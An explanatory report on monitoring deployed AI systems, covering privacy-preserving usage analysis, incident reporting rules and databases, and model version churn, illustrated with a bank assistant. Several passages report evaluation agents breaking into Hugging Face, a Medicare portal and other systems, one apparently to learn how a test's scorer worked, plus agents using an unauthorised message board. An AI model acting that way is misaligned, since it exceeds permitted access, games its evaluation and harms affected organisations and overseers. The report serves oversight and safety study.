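The minimum group size protects customers because a description of thousands of people reveals little about any one of them. The minimum also hides harms that affect only a few customers. Suppose the bank runs a similar system on all one million conversations, with a minimum of 50 per group. If the 12 bereaved customers form their own group, the system discards it.

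More likely, the algorithm puts them in a larger group, say 2,000 conversations about the accounts of people who have died. The model that writes the description is given 50 of the summaries, chosen at random, so there is only a 26% chance that the sample includes any of the 12. If it does include one, the model will probably leave it out of the description, since its instructions ask for a name that reflects most of the group. The summary may not mention the error anyway. A summary of what the customer asked for would record that she wanted to know about her father's overdraft, which is true of many customers who got the right answer.

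The bank could add a question about whether the assistant told the customer to repay a relative's debt, but only if someone had already thought of that problem. Even then, a strict minimum count for reporting would suppress the result, which would be 12.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" and say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes automatic anonymisation and aggregation when the company uses Clio for research or to study overall product use. That description doesn't cover Clio's use in safety investigations.

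### Newer systems

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot of the tool in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions and received only descriptions and counts for groups of conversations.

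The pilot showed that errors are hard to catch when nobody can compare the categories with the underlying conversations. The results are also sensitive to how researchers word their questions. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude data because people use the two systems differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company discarded all the results for one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

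The appendix also warns against questions that force the model to find a problem. If the bank asked what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, the model would name a fault in every one, however trivial, so the bank would have to let the model answer "nothing".

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation but plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies, which will hide more small groups. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private facts from artificial medical conversations in a local copy of Clio, and they dispute that Anthropic's audit rules out such leaks. Anthropic considers attacks of this general kind possible but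 far too difficult to be worth the effort.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, object that Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions, which future models may do better or worse. Their alternative uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. For every possible output,

**P(output with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it) + δ**

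Here ε and δ are small numbers the designer chooses, and smaller values give more privacy. Urania adds random noise when it forms groups and when it counts their members, and it skips any group whose noisy count is too low. It then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, adds noise to the keyword counts, and has a language model write each description from the most common keywords alone. Because the model never receives the conversations, it can't leak one by failing to follow its instructions.

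The formula also shows why such a system can't reliably find isolated harms. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a report that would mention inherited debts 1% of the time without a particular customer's conversation can mention them at most about 2.7% of the time with it. This limit protects her privacy, but it also prevents the report from reliably revealing a harm that happened only to her. The guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for a customer who has 20 of them.

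*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper from OpenAI's study of its own users, sorts conversations into categories that the researchers defined in advance, whereas Clio forms its groups from the data. According to the HBS AI Institute, the study covered about 1.1 million conversations. Software first removed personal details, and language models then classified the messages. No one on the research team saw the messages' content. Some of the analysis took place in a "data clean room", a secure environment that accepts only pre-approved queries. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that these queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

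This method is good for measuring broad trends. For example, the study found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all use. But the method wasn't designed to look for harm. A harm without its own category would be counted under another one, and a clean room with a minimum of 100 users would return no results for a group of 12 customers.

### Zero data retention

Some business customers don't want the developer to keep their conversations. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer or host agrees not to store the customer's inputs and outputs after returning the answer, though terms and exceptions vary by contract. Tamkin and colleagues exclude organisations with these agreements from Clio, including from its safety investigations.

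The developer can still do some monitoring under such an agreement, because the text has to pass through its machines. If the contract allows, it could run a classifier during the few seconds of processing, block dangerous answers and count them. It could also record response times and message lengths, and it can always test the model on its own questions.

A company that can count flagged conversations but not read them can't review a conversation after a complaint or run a new monitor on last month's traffic. It would also struggle to spot misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests, and it can't check how many of the flags were false alarms.

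A developer's promise of zero retention doesn't stop the bank or its vendor from keeping their own logs. Zero retention may suit the bank, as long as either the bank or the vendor stores and checks the conversations. If each assumes the other is doing so, nobody can investigate the 12 overdraft cases.

### Stored logs and isolated networks

Logs are also a security risk. Someone who steals the assistant's logs gets everything customers have typed since the last deletion, which is more than they would get by breaking into the assistant and seeing what it can reach that day. If 10% of the bank's conversations contained private information, as in Anthropic's sample, 30 days of logs would hold about 100,000 such conversations and a year of logs about 1.2 million. The share is probably higher at a bank. Each monitoring supplier that receives a copy of the logs is another place they could be stolen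 from.

Deleting logs sooner reduces this risk but destroys evidence of errors that take months to emerge. One compromise is to store less about most conversations. The bank could keep the date, the model version and the documents used for each answer for a year, but keep the full text that long only for conversations that a monitor flagged or that were randomly sampled. It would then have the text of most of the overdraft cases only if the monitor detected the error at the time.

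Some organisations go further and run AI systems on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Rao and colleagues report that a workshop participant asked how to monitor systems on such a network, but they record no answer. They note that some monitoring tools are meant to run entirely within one organisation. The model, the monitor and the logs all have to be on the isolated network. No telemetry reaches the developer, and staff can't send conversations to a judge hosted elsewhere. Staff also have to carry in new test questions and monitor updates by hand, so these may be months old.

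Isolating an AI system helps monitoring in one way, because nobody outside can silently change the model. But isolated systems often have few users. If 40 people use the system, a rule against reporting on groups smaller than 50 would hide everything they do. Without the minimum, even a simple count could identify one person. Monitoring an isolated system therefore depends mostly on staff with permission to read the logs.

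### Whether aggregate monitoring is enough

Aggregate monitoring arguably resolves the conflict for common faults, because the bank can learn what it needs without identifying anyone. To correct an out-of-date fee page, for example, the bank needs to know that many customers are getting the wrong fee, but it doesn't need their names.

Aggregation can also reveal things that reading individual chats would miss. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the conversations were evidence of coordinated abuse. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

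However, Anthropic went beyond aggregate data in the keyword case. It investigated the accounts before removing them, and it used Clio without the usual privacy thresholds. The example supports using aggregate data to find problems, but Anthropic still needed identifiable records to deal with this one.

The opposing view is that some harms need identifiable records from the start, and the best reason is that victims need a remedy. Suppose one of the bereaved customers mentions her payment to a lawyer and then complains to the bank. If the bank has kept its logs, it can search for similar conversations, find the other 11 customers and return their money. Neither a report that "some customers ask about inherited debts" nor an exact count of 12 would help the bank find them.

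This argument is convincing, but it justifies less access than its supporters might want. It shows that someone must be able to trace a harm to a customer, not that employees should browse conversations freely or that the developer should know customers' names. The bank could replace names with codes, store the key to the codes separately, and let a few authorised employees open a conversation only for a recorded reason.

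Even limited access intrudes on people's privacy, and most of those affected have suffered no harm. In the earlier example, employees had to read about 40,000 conversations, nearly all of them harmless, to look for serious errors. That is about 4% of the month's total, so the bank can't honestly tell customers that nobody reads their chats. It could say that staff read a small share of them to check for mistakes, and it should say so before the customer starts typing.

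## Reporting and sharing incidents

Suppose the bank finds the 12 bereaved customers and returns their money. The vendor sells the same assistant to other banks, and some of their customers are probably getting the same wrong advice about a parent's overdraft. Those banks will find out only if someone tells them. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about incidents among the obstacles that affect every kind of monitoring, and they report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents.

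### Incidents, near misses, flaws and vulnerabilities

Reports about AI systems can concern near misses and security vulnerabilities as well as incidents and flaws.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm | The assistant gives a wrong mortgage date, and the customer pays late and is fined |
| Near miss | An event that could easily have caused harm but didn't | The assistant gives a wrong mortgage date, but the customer rings the branch to check |
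| Flaw | A condition that can lead to harm or a breach of policy | The assistant's documents contain an out-of-date table of payment dates |
| Security vulnerability | A flaw that lets someone get access or control they shouldn't have | A carefully worded message makes the assistant reveal another customer's balance |

The software industry has an established routine for reporting vulnerabilities, in which the finder tells the maker privately, the maker fixes the flaw, and then they publish the details. There is no comparable routine for reporting errors like an AI system giving someone the wrong date for a mortgage.

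The label on a report can affect who reads it and how fast. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later notified the agency in charge by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the email concerned a "security vulnerability", though it also explained what the model had done on the server. The agency's cybersecurity staff spent the first few days confirming that the vulnerability existed, and rated the impact as "low". The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Ministers might have heard sooner if the email had been labelled as a report of a break-in by an AI agent.

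### A small loss for thousands of people

Official definitions work best for dramatic events. Suppose the bank's assistant tells customers that transfers abroad are free when they cost $3. In one month, 8,000 customers make a transfer because of this and lose $24,000 in total.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, including harm to property. This definition would probably cover this case, and the 8,000 losses could make up a single incident. The OECD calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards", a label that covers near misses and many flaws.

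The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident". It includes serious harm to property, but nobody here lost more than a few dollars, and the Act doesn't specify whether to add small losses together. If the assistant had quoted worse loan terms to members of one ethnic group, the case could count as a serious incident, because the category also includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum loss per person for those breaches.

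California's law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would not cover the transfer fees. It mainly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and its financial threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

Even a record that includes the error may not show how large it was. One entry for 8,000 customers counts the same as one entry for one customer who lost $3. A useful record would also give the number of people affected and the typical loss, but the bank can only supply these if it has kept the conversations.

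### What the public databases count

Three public collections track AI incidents around the world. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically gathers news stories and sorts them into incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions, which editors review, and accepts alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system played a part. The MIT AI Risk Repository labels entries from the AI Incident Database with details such as the type of risk and publishes them in a spreadsheet. Its figures therefore can't serve as an independent check on the database's.

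Dai, Raji and colleagues observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that entries in such collections are typically news events and generally focus on misuse. Their example is an entry about police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. The harm was that the police used the software at all, so the entry reveals little about when the software makes mistakes. The transfer-fee error would probably never appear in any of the collections, because a $3 overcharge is unlikely to make the news.

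Reliance on the news also affects the dates of entries. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but the breaches it describes took place between April and July, so a chart of entries by month would put them in the wrong month. Time zones can also make dates differ. The AI Incident Database puts the Medicare access on 18 June, while Information Age puts it between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in Europe and America. Anyone who merged two databases by date could count this event twice.

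The total number of entries is harder to interpret than it looks. The newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1075 when Dai and colleagues checked, and the Medicare case is number 1707. It would be easy to conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous, but the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

**recorded incidents = uses × share of uses that cause harm × share of harms that get recorded**

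If people use AI twice as much and journalists become 50% more likely to report a given harm, the number of entries in the database triples even though each use is as safe as before. Dividing by usage figures, as the regulator did earlier with complaints about two models, corrects only for the increase in use. To correct for the change in reporting, someone would need to look for harms independently of the news and count how many the database had missed.

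The databases are still useful as collections of examples. A bank about to launch an assistant could read the entries about chatbots and test for the same failures.

### Who must report to whom

Governments can also require companies to report. The main AI-specific duties in the EU, California and New York are as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
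| EU AI Act, Article 73, for providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident: death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No automatic publication | With the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
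| EU AI Act, Article 55, for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication | 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, for developers who sign it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication | August 2025 |
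| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | Critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
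| New York's RAISE Act, for large frontier developers | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office | 1 January 2027 |

The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. After first reporting an incident, a developer that follows the code must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

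None of these rules would cover the bank's transfer fees, because the assistant is not a high-risk system, neither the bank nor the vendor trains frontier models, and the harm is too small. Other laws might apply to other faults. For example, if the assistant revealed one customer's details to another, EU data protection law would normally require the bank to notify the authority within 72 hours.

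The reporting duties also do little to spread knowledge between companies. Reports go to governments, and the public gets at most an anonymised annual summary. A regulator could use the reports to investigate a developer or warn others, but a bank can't consult them when it needs to know whether its model has a dangerous fault.

All the fixed deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has happened. A company that monitors badly may not learn of incidents it would otherwise have to report.

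### How long disclosure took in 2026

Several cases from 2026 show how much time can pass before that point. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations.

| Case | Event | Developer discovers it | Affected organisations learn of it | Public disclosure | Event to disclosure |
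|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in itself in the week of 13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 5 days for Hugging Face, 10 for OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent on 10 September, read on 11 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Earliest in April | 24 July | Notices sent on 27 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |

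The dates for the break-in come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dates for Anthropic's incidents come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Medicare dates come from government documents reported by Information Age, except for the date of the public announcement, which comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

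All of these cases arose in the companies' own tests. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases happened during evaluations of hacking skills, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying the Medicare case also happened during "an internal evaluation". The cases are therefore evidence of how companies discover and report incidents, but not of how often AI systems harm customers. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't apply to a bank's assistant, because it hasn't been instructed to break into systems.

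Most of the delay came before discovery. Anthropic did not notice the earliest breach for about three months, then took three days to notify the affected organisations and another three to publish. In the Medicare case, 54 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, another 29 before it sent the email, and 14 more before the public heard about it. A stricter reporting deadline would have shortened only the last two periods.

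The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro. The company had found the case in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so it may have had many candidates to check. Still, it could have sent a short warning first and the details later, as the EU code of practice allows. The code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 17 August, but it may not have applied because the agent was internal. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported anything to the AI Office.

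It can also be unclear when a company becomes aware of an incident. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. In this report's terms, the company had seen a flaw and perhaps a near miss, but the laws in the table require reports mainly after serious harm.

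The affected organisations did not reliably detect the intrusions. The two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, and Australia's systems had also missed the intrusion. Hugging Face did detect its own break-in, but said in its notice of 16 July that it didn't know which model was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its role only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

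One company's disclosure also helped another find its own incidents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. Without that announcement, the three breaches might have stayed hidden much longer. This is the best evidence from 2026 that sharing incidents is worth the effort, though it is only one example.

Early reports can be wrong in important details. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models that broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. The non-profit METR later examined the agents' records, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better wouldn't remove that motive. Anyone who copies the first account into a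 database should therefore expect to revise it.

Recipients of a report can also cause delays. The Australian agency read OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived and took the portal offline four days later. When a minister's office learned that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, staff worried that it might disclose this one too. The agency's security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. He may have had good reasons, since publishing a vulnerability before someone has fixed it can invite further attacks, but such agreements also keep other possible victims from learning about the risk.

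The same emails mention that OpenAI had reportedly given itself six business days to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. These deadlines are short, but OpenAI decides when an incident is ready to disclose.

Finally, the table probably makes disclosure look faster than it is, because it leaves out the incidents that nobody has disclosed yet, and those have the longest delays.

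### Reporting flaws before they cause harm

It would be better to hear about faults before they do damage. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for outsiders to report flaws they find in general-purpose AI. Suppose a researcher discovers a message that makes a bank's AI assistant reveal other customers' balances. At present, she might not know whether to tell the bank, the vendor or the developer, or whether one of them would sue her for testing the message.

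1. She fills in a standard report that identifies the system and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and describes the policy it violates and who might suffer. She also follows agreed rules, such as not keeping any customer data.
2. Developers run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, including safety problems that ordinary security programmes exclude, and they promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
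3. A coordination centre passes the report to every organisation that may be affected.

The coordination centre matters because a flaw in one AI system often affects others. The same message might work on assistants at other banks, or on models from other developers. If a researcher told only one bank, the other systems would remain vulnerable.

This system works better for flaws that someone can demonstrate than for a mistake that happens once in 50 conversations. Whoever receives the report of such a mistake may try the question a few times, get correct answers and close the case. Dai and colleagues also point out that most such programmes resolve reports one at a time, so they may miss a pattern that only shows up across many reports.

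Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting" to find those patterns. People affected by a particular AI system report experiences they consider harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time and decides what evidence would trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity.

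Their working model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Anyone can report a health problem after a vaccination, and one report proves very little because people fall ill for many reasons. But unusually frequent reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination were a reason to investigate further. For AI, they suggest that a hospital could collect clinicians' reports about software that writes up appointments. The hospital might learn that the software tends to make mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, and could then warn its clinicians and tell the software company.

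In the case of the transfer-fee error, suppose the bank normally gets ten complaints a month about transfer fees, and one in 200 misled customers complains. The 8,000 misled customers would add 40 complaints. The monthly number would usually vary by about three by chance, so a jump from 10 to 50 would be unmistakable, even though each complaint involves only $3.

Pooling reports between banks can reveal harms that no single bank would notice. Suppose 20 banks use the same AI assistant, and at each bank it misleads 400 customers about transfer fees. Each bank gets about 12 complaints instead of the 10 it would expect, which is well within its normal variation. Together the banks get about 240 complaints instead of 200. Chance usually moves that total by only about 14, so a rise of 40 is a good reason to look into transfer fees.

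The number of complaints doesn't show how many customers were misled, however. Forty extra complaints could come from 8,000 misled customers if one in 200 complains, or from 400 if one in ten does. The method would also fail for the bereaved customers, who believe the assistant's advice and so have no reason to complain. Even if one in 200 of them did, 12 cases a month would produce only about one complaint every 17 months.

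Social media already serves as an informal version of such a system, as it did when users complained about GPT-4o's flattery. Dai and colleagues warn that it favours problems that make a funny or shocking post over ones like a wrong transfer fee. Their own analysis of a ChatGPT forum found that posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to grow substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone could have spotted this almost as it happened, but without usage data Dai and colleagues can't tell how common such use was or whether the new model caused the growth.

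According to the paper, no full version of aggregated reporting for AI is known to be in mainstream use. The paper argues for the idea but doesn't test it, so it is unclear how many people would report, or how easily a competitor or campaign group could flood the system with false reports.

### The comparison with aviation

People who propose incident reporting for AI often cite aviation. Dai and colleagues name the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as one of their inspirations. The system grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when an airliner hit a mountain on its approach, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same accident. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

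The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over handling the reports in 1976.

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member reports a mistake or dangerous situation to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence.
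2. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, read the report and may ring the reporter with questions.
3. They remove the names and other identifying details, and return a dated slip as proof that the person reported.
4. If the FAA later finds the violation by other means, the reporter can show the slip and usually avoid a penalty. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the reporter must have filed within ten days and have had no proven violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded.
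5. NASA sends out alerts about urgent hazards and publishes the anonymised reports.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, probably because people trust the recipient, benefit personally from reporting, and can see the results. It is harder to tell how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved over the same period. NASA also warns that the reports are voluntary and can't be used to measure how common a problem is, a limitation that AI incident databases share.

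Parts of aviation incident reporting would transfer well to AI. Like pilots, bank employees who use an AI system in their work know the correct procedures, notice when something nearly goes wrong, and may hide it for fear of blame. A neutral body could collect reports of their near misses and remove the bank's name before sharing them.

The comparison with pilots is weaker for AI customers and developers. Customers often can't tell that an answer was wrong, whereas a pilot usually knows that she flew at the wrong altitude. Customers also have no licence that a regulator could promise not to act against. An engineer at a developer may fear his employer more than the government, and the developer may fear being sued, so a regulator's waiver wouldn't fully protect either of them.

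Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. A report of a misread chart could have come from any of thousands of US pilots, but only a few companies could have run the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Removing the names of the company and model from such a report might not disguise them, and other users of the model would lose the information they most need. AI models also change faster than aircraft. A report about a fault in an airliner can be useful for decades, while the model in an AI report may no longer be in use within a year.

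The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents independently and can demand evidence, so it doesn't have to rely on voluntary reports. METR had no such power when it investigated the Hugging Face case. OpenAI invited METR's team, set the dates it could examine, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. Its three investigators spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read without AI agents, which were often unreliable. They stand by their conclusions and say the redactions left out nothing important to them except where the report indicates. But they acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced how they drafted and edited the report.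 An investigator with legal powers wouldn't have had this concern, because it wouldn't depend on invitations.

### Organisations that share incidents

The leading developers agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through an industry association, but the public can't see most of what they exchange. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 went further by publishing results. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information, and the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents involved agents that the companies use internally, so the report covers few of the faults that a bank's customers would meet.

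Governments have mostly added AI to existing arrangements for cybersecurity. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a guide for companies that want to share information with it about AI-related attacks and vulnerabilities. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a type of organisation through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats. Australia launched an AI Safety Institute in early 2026, but it heard about the Medicare incident nine days after OpenAI's email, on the same day as the prime minister's office. The agency's security chief explained that his team had concentrated on confirming and fixing the problem as a cyber incident.

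Banks already have a sharing centre of this type, FS-ISAC, which circulates warnings about cyber threats among financial firms. The bank could use it to warn others about a message that extracts customers' balances. The wrong advice about a dead parent's overdraft falls outside its scope because it involves no attacker or breach. For now, the bank would have to report that error to the vendor and hope that the vendor tells its other customers.

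## Keeping up with changing models and growing use

The model that made the overdraft error may no longer be running by the time the vendor has heard about the error and warned its other customers. Rao and colleagues treat the pace of change as a separate group of barriers, and they also list the difficulty of scaling systems up quickly. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

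### Four kinds of change

Every monitoring method assumes that something stays the same. Four kinds of change each break a different assumption.

| Change | Example at the bank | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retires the model, and the vendor moves the assistant to its successor | Earlier test results and error rates still describe the assistant |
| Silent change | The host alters its serving software and tells nobody | The same model name means the same behaviour |
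| New features or uses | The bank lets the assistant dispute card payments, or customers start asking it about tax | The rubric covers what the assistant does |
| Growth in volume | Conversations rise from one million a month to three million | Staff can review enough of them |

When a bank's AI assistant moves to a new version, the bank knows when to start a new baseline. If the model changes without notice, the bank may keep the old baseline and average good weeks with bad ones. People may also start using the assistant for something new, such as tax advice, and it can give terrible answers while every chart looks normal.

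Real changes don't always fit one row. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name, both in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026), the company promised more natural answers with fewer long bulleted lists. OpenAI announced the update, so it wasn't silent, but a vendor that watched only the model's name would have missed it. A change of style can matter to a bank if, for example, a shorter answer leaves out the condition on a free withdrawal.

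Heavy use can change which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains that subscribers on two plans could send 160 messages every three hours, after which ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. A bank employee who tested ChatGPT with 20 questions would not have seen the smaller model that a colleague was using after reaching the limit.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.5 arrived seven weeks after GPT-5.4, as 9to5Mac reported. The version number rose by only 0.1, but the change was much larger than that suggests, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* (2026). A vendor that retested lightly because of the small increase in the number would have made a mistake.

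Naveed and colleagues warn that changes to models, data pipelines, infrastructure and applications can affect one another in unexpected ways. If the vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions in the same week that it changes the model, the bank can't tell which change caused a rise in complaints. Making one change at a time would help, though the vendor doesn't control all of them.

### How long a model stays in service

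OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), and withdrew it from ChatGPT 174 days later, on 14 October. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported the planned withdrawal in September. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's announcements, lists the retirement notice under 14 October, with API access unchanged.

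Suppose bank employees use ChatGPT to draft letters to customers, and the bank wants to know whether the letters are getting worse. The bank needs 30 days of letters as a baseline and 60 days to learn whether a letter contained a mistake.

**useful period = time in service − baseline − label delay = 174 − 30 − 60 = 84 days**

The last labels for the baseline arrive on day 90, more than halfway through the model's time in ChatGPT, so the bank can't make a complete comparison before then. That leaves 84 days in which a comparison could still lead the bank to change how employees use this model.

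The 30 and 60 days are assumptions, and a bank that learned of mistakes within a week would have 137 useful days. The table applies the same assumptions to other models. If a model's identifier contains a date, the table uses it as the starting date, though it may differ from the public release date by a day or so.

| Model | Where | In service | Days | Useful days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | 13 November 2025 to 11 March 2026 | 118 | 28 |
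| GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT | 9 July to 23 December 2026 (planned) | 167 | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT | 23 April to 14 October 2026 | 174 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's API | 29 September 2025 to 30 November 2026 (tentative) | 427 | 337 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's API | 7 August 2025 to 11 December 2026 | 491 | 401 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI's API | 13 November 2025 to 1 April 2027 | 504 | 414 |

The date for Claude comes from TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a list compiled from the developers' pages. The other dates come from OpenAI's notices.

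How quickly a model changes depends heavily on how an organisation gets it. GPT-5.1 lasted about four months in ChatGPT and will last more than 16 months in the API. The bank's assistant runs through an API, so the vendor has time for a proper comparison. Employees who use ChatGPT directly have much less time, and they may not notice the change. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations and users' custom versions of ChatGPT move automatically to a newer model.

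Models in ChatGPT will probably continue to have short lifetimes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it will generally retire models "two generations back", which frees computing power for newer ones. Under that policy, models will be retired sooner if OpenAI releases new ones faster.

### What version pinning changes

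A vendor can protect itself from some changes by pinning a version, which means asking the API for a dated snapshot, such as GPT-5 as of 7 August 2025, instead of a general name that the model's developer can switch to a newer model. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant to developers under one such general name, "chat-latest", according to Quartz (2026).

Pinning lets the vendor choose the day of the change. The vendor can also run the old and new versions side by side, which OpenAI recommends before a switch. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces the number of answers the bank has to grade. Suppose the old model gets 4% of questions wrong and the new one gets 5% wrong, including 2% that both get wrong. With a separate random sample for each model, the bank would have to grade about 5,300 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, again using a one-sided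 test at the 5% level. If both models answer the same questions, about 3,100 questions are enough, so the bank would grade about 6,200 answers in total instead of 10,600.

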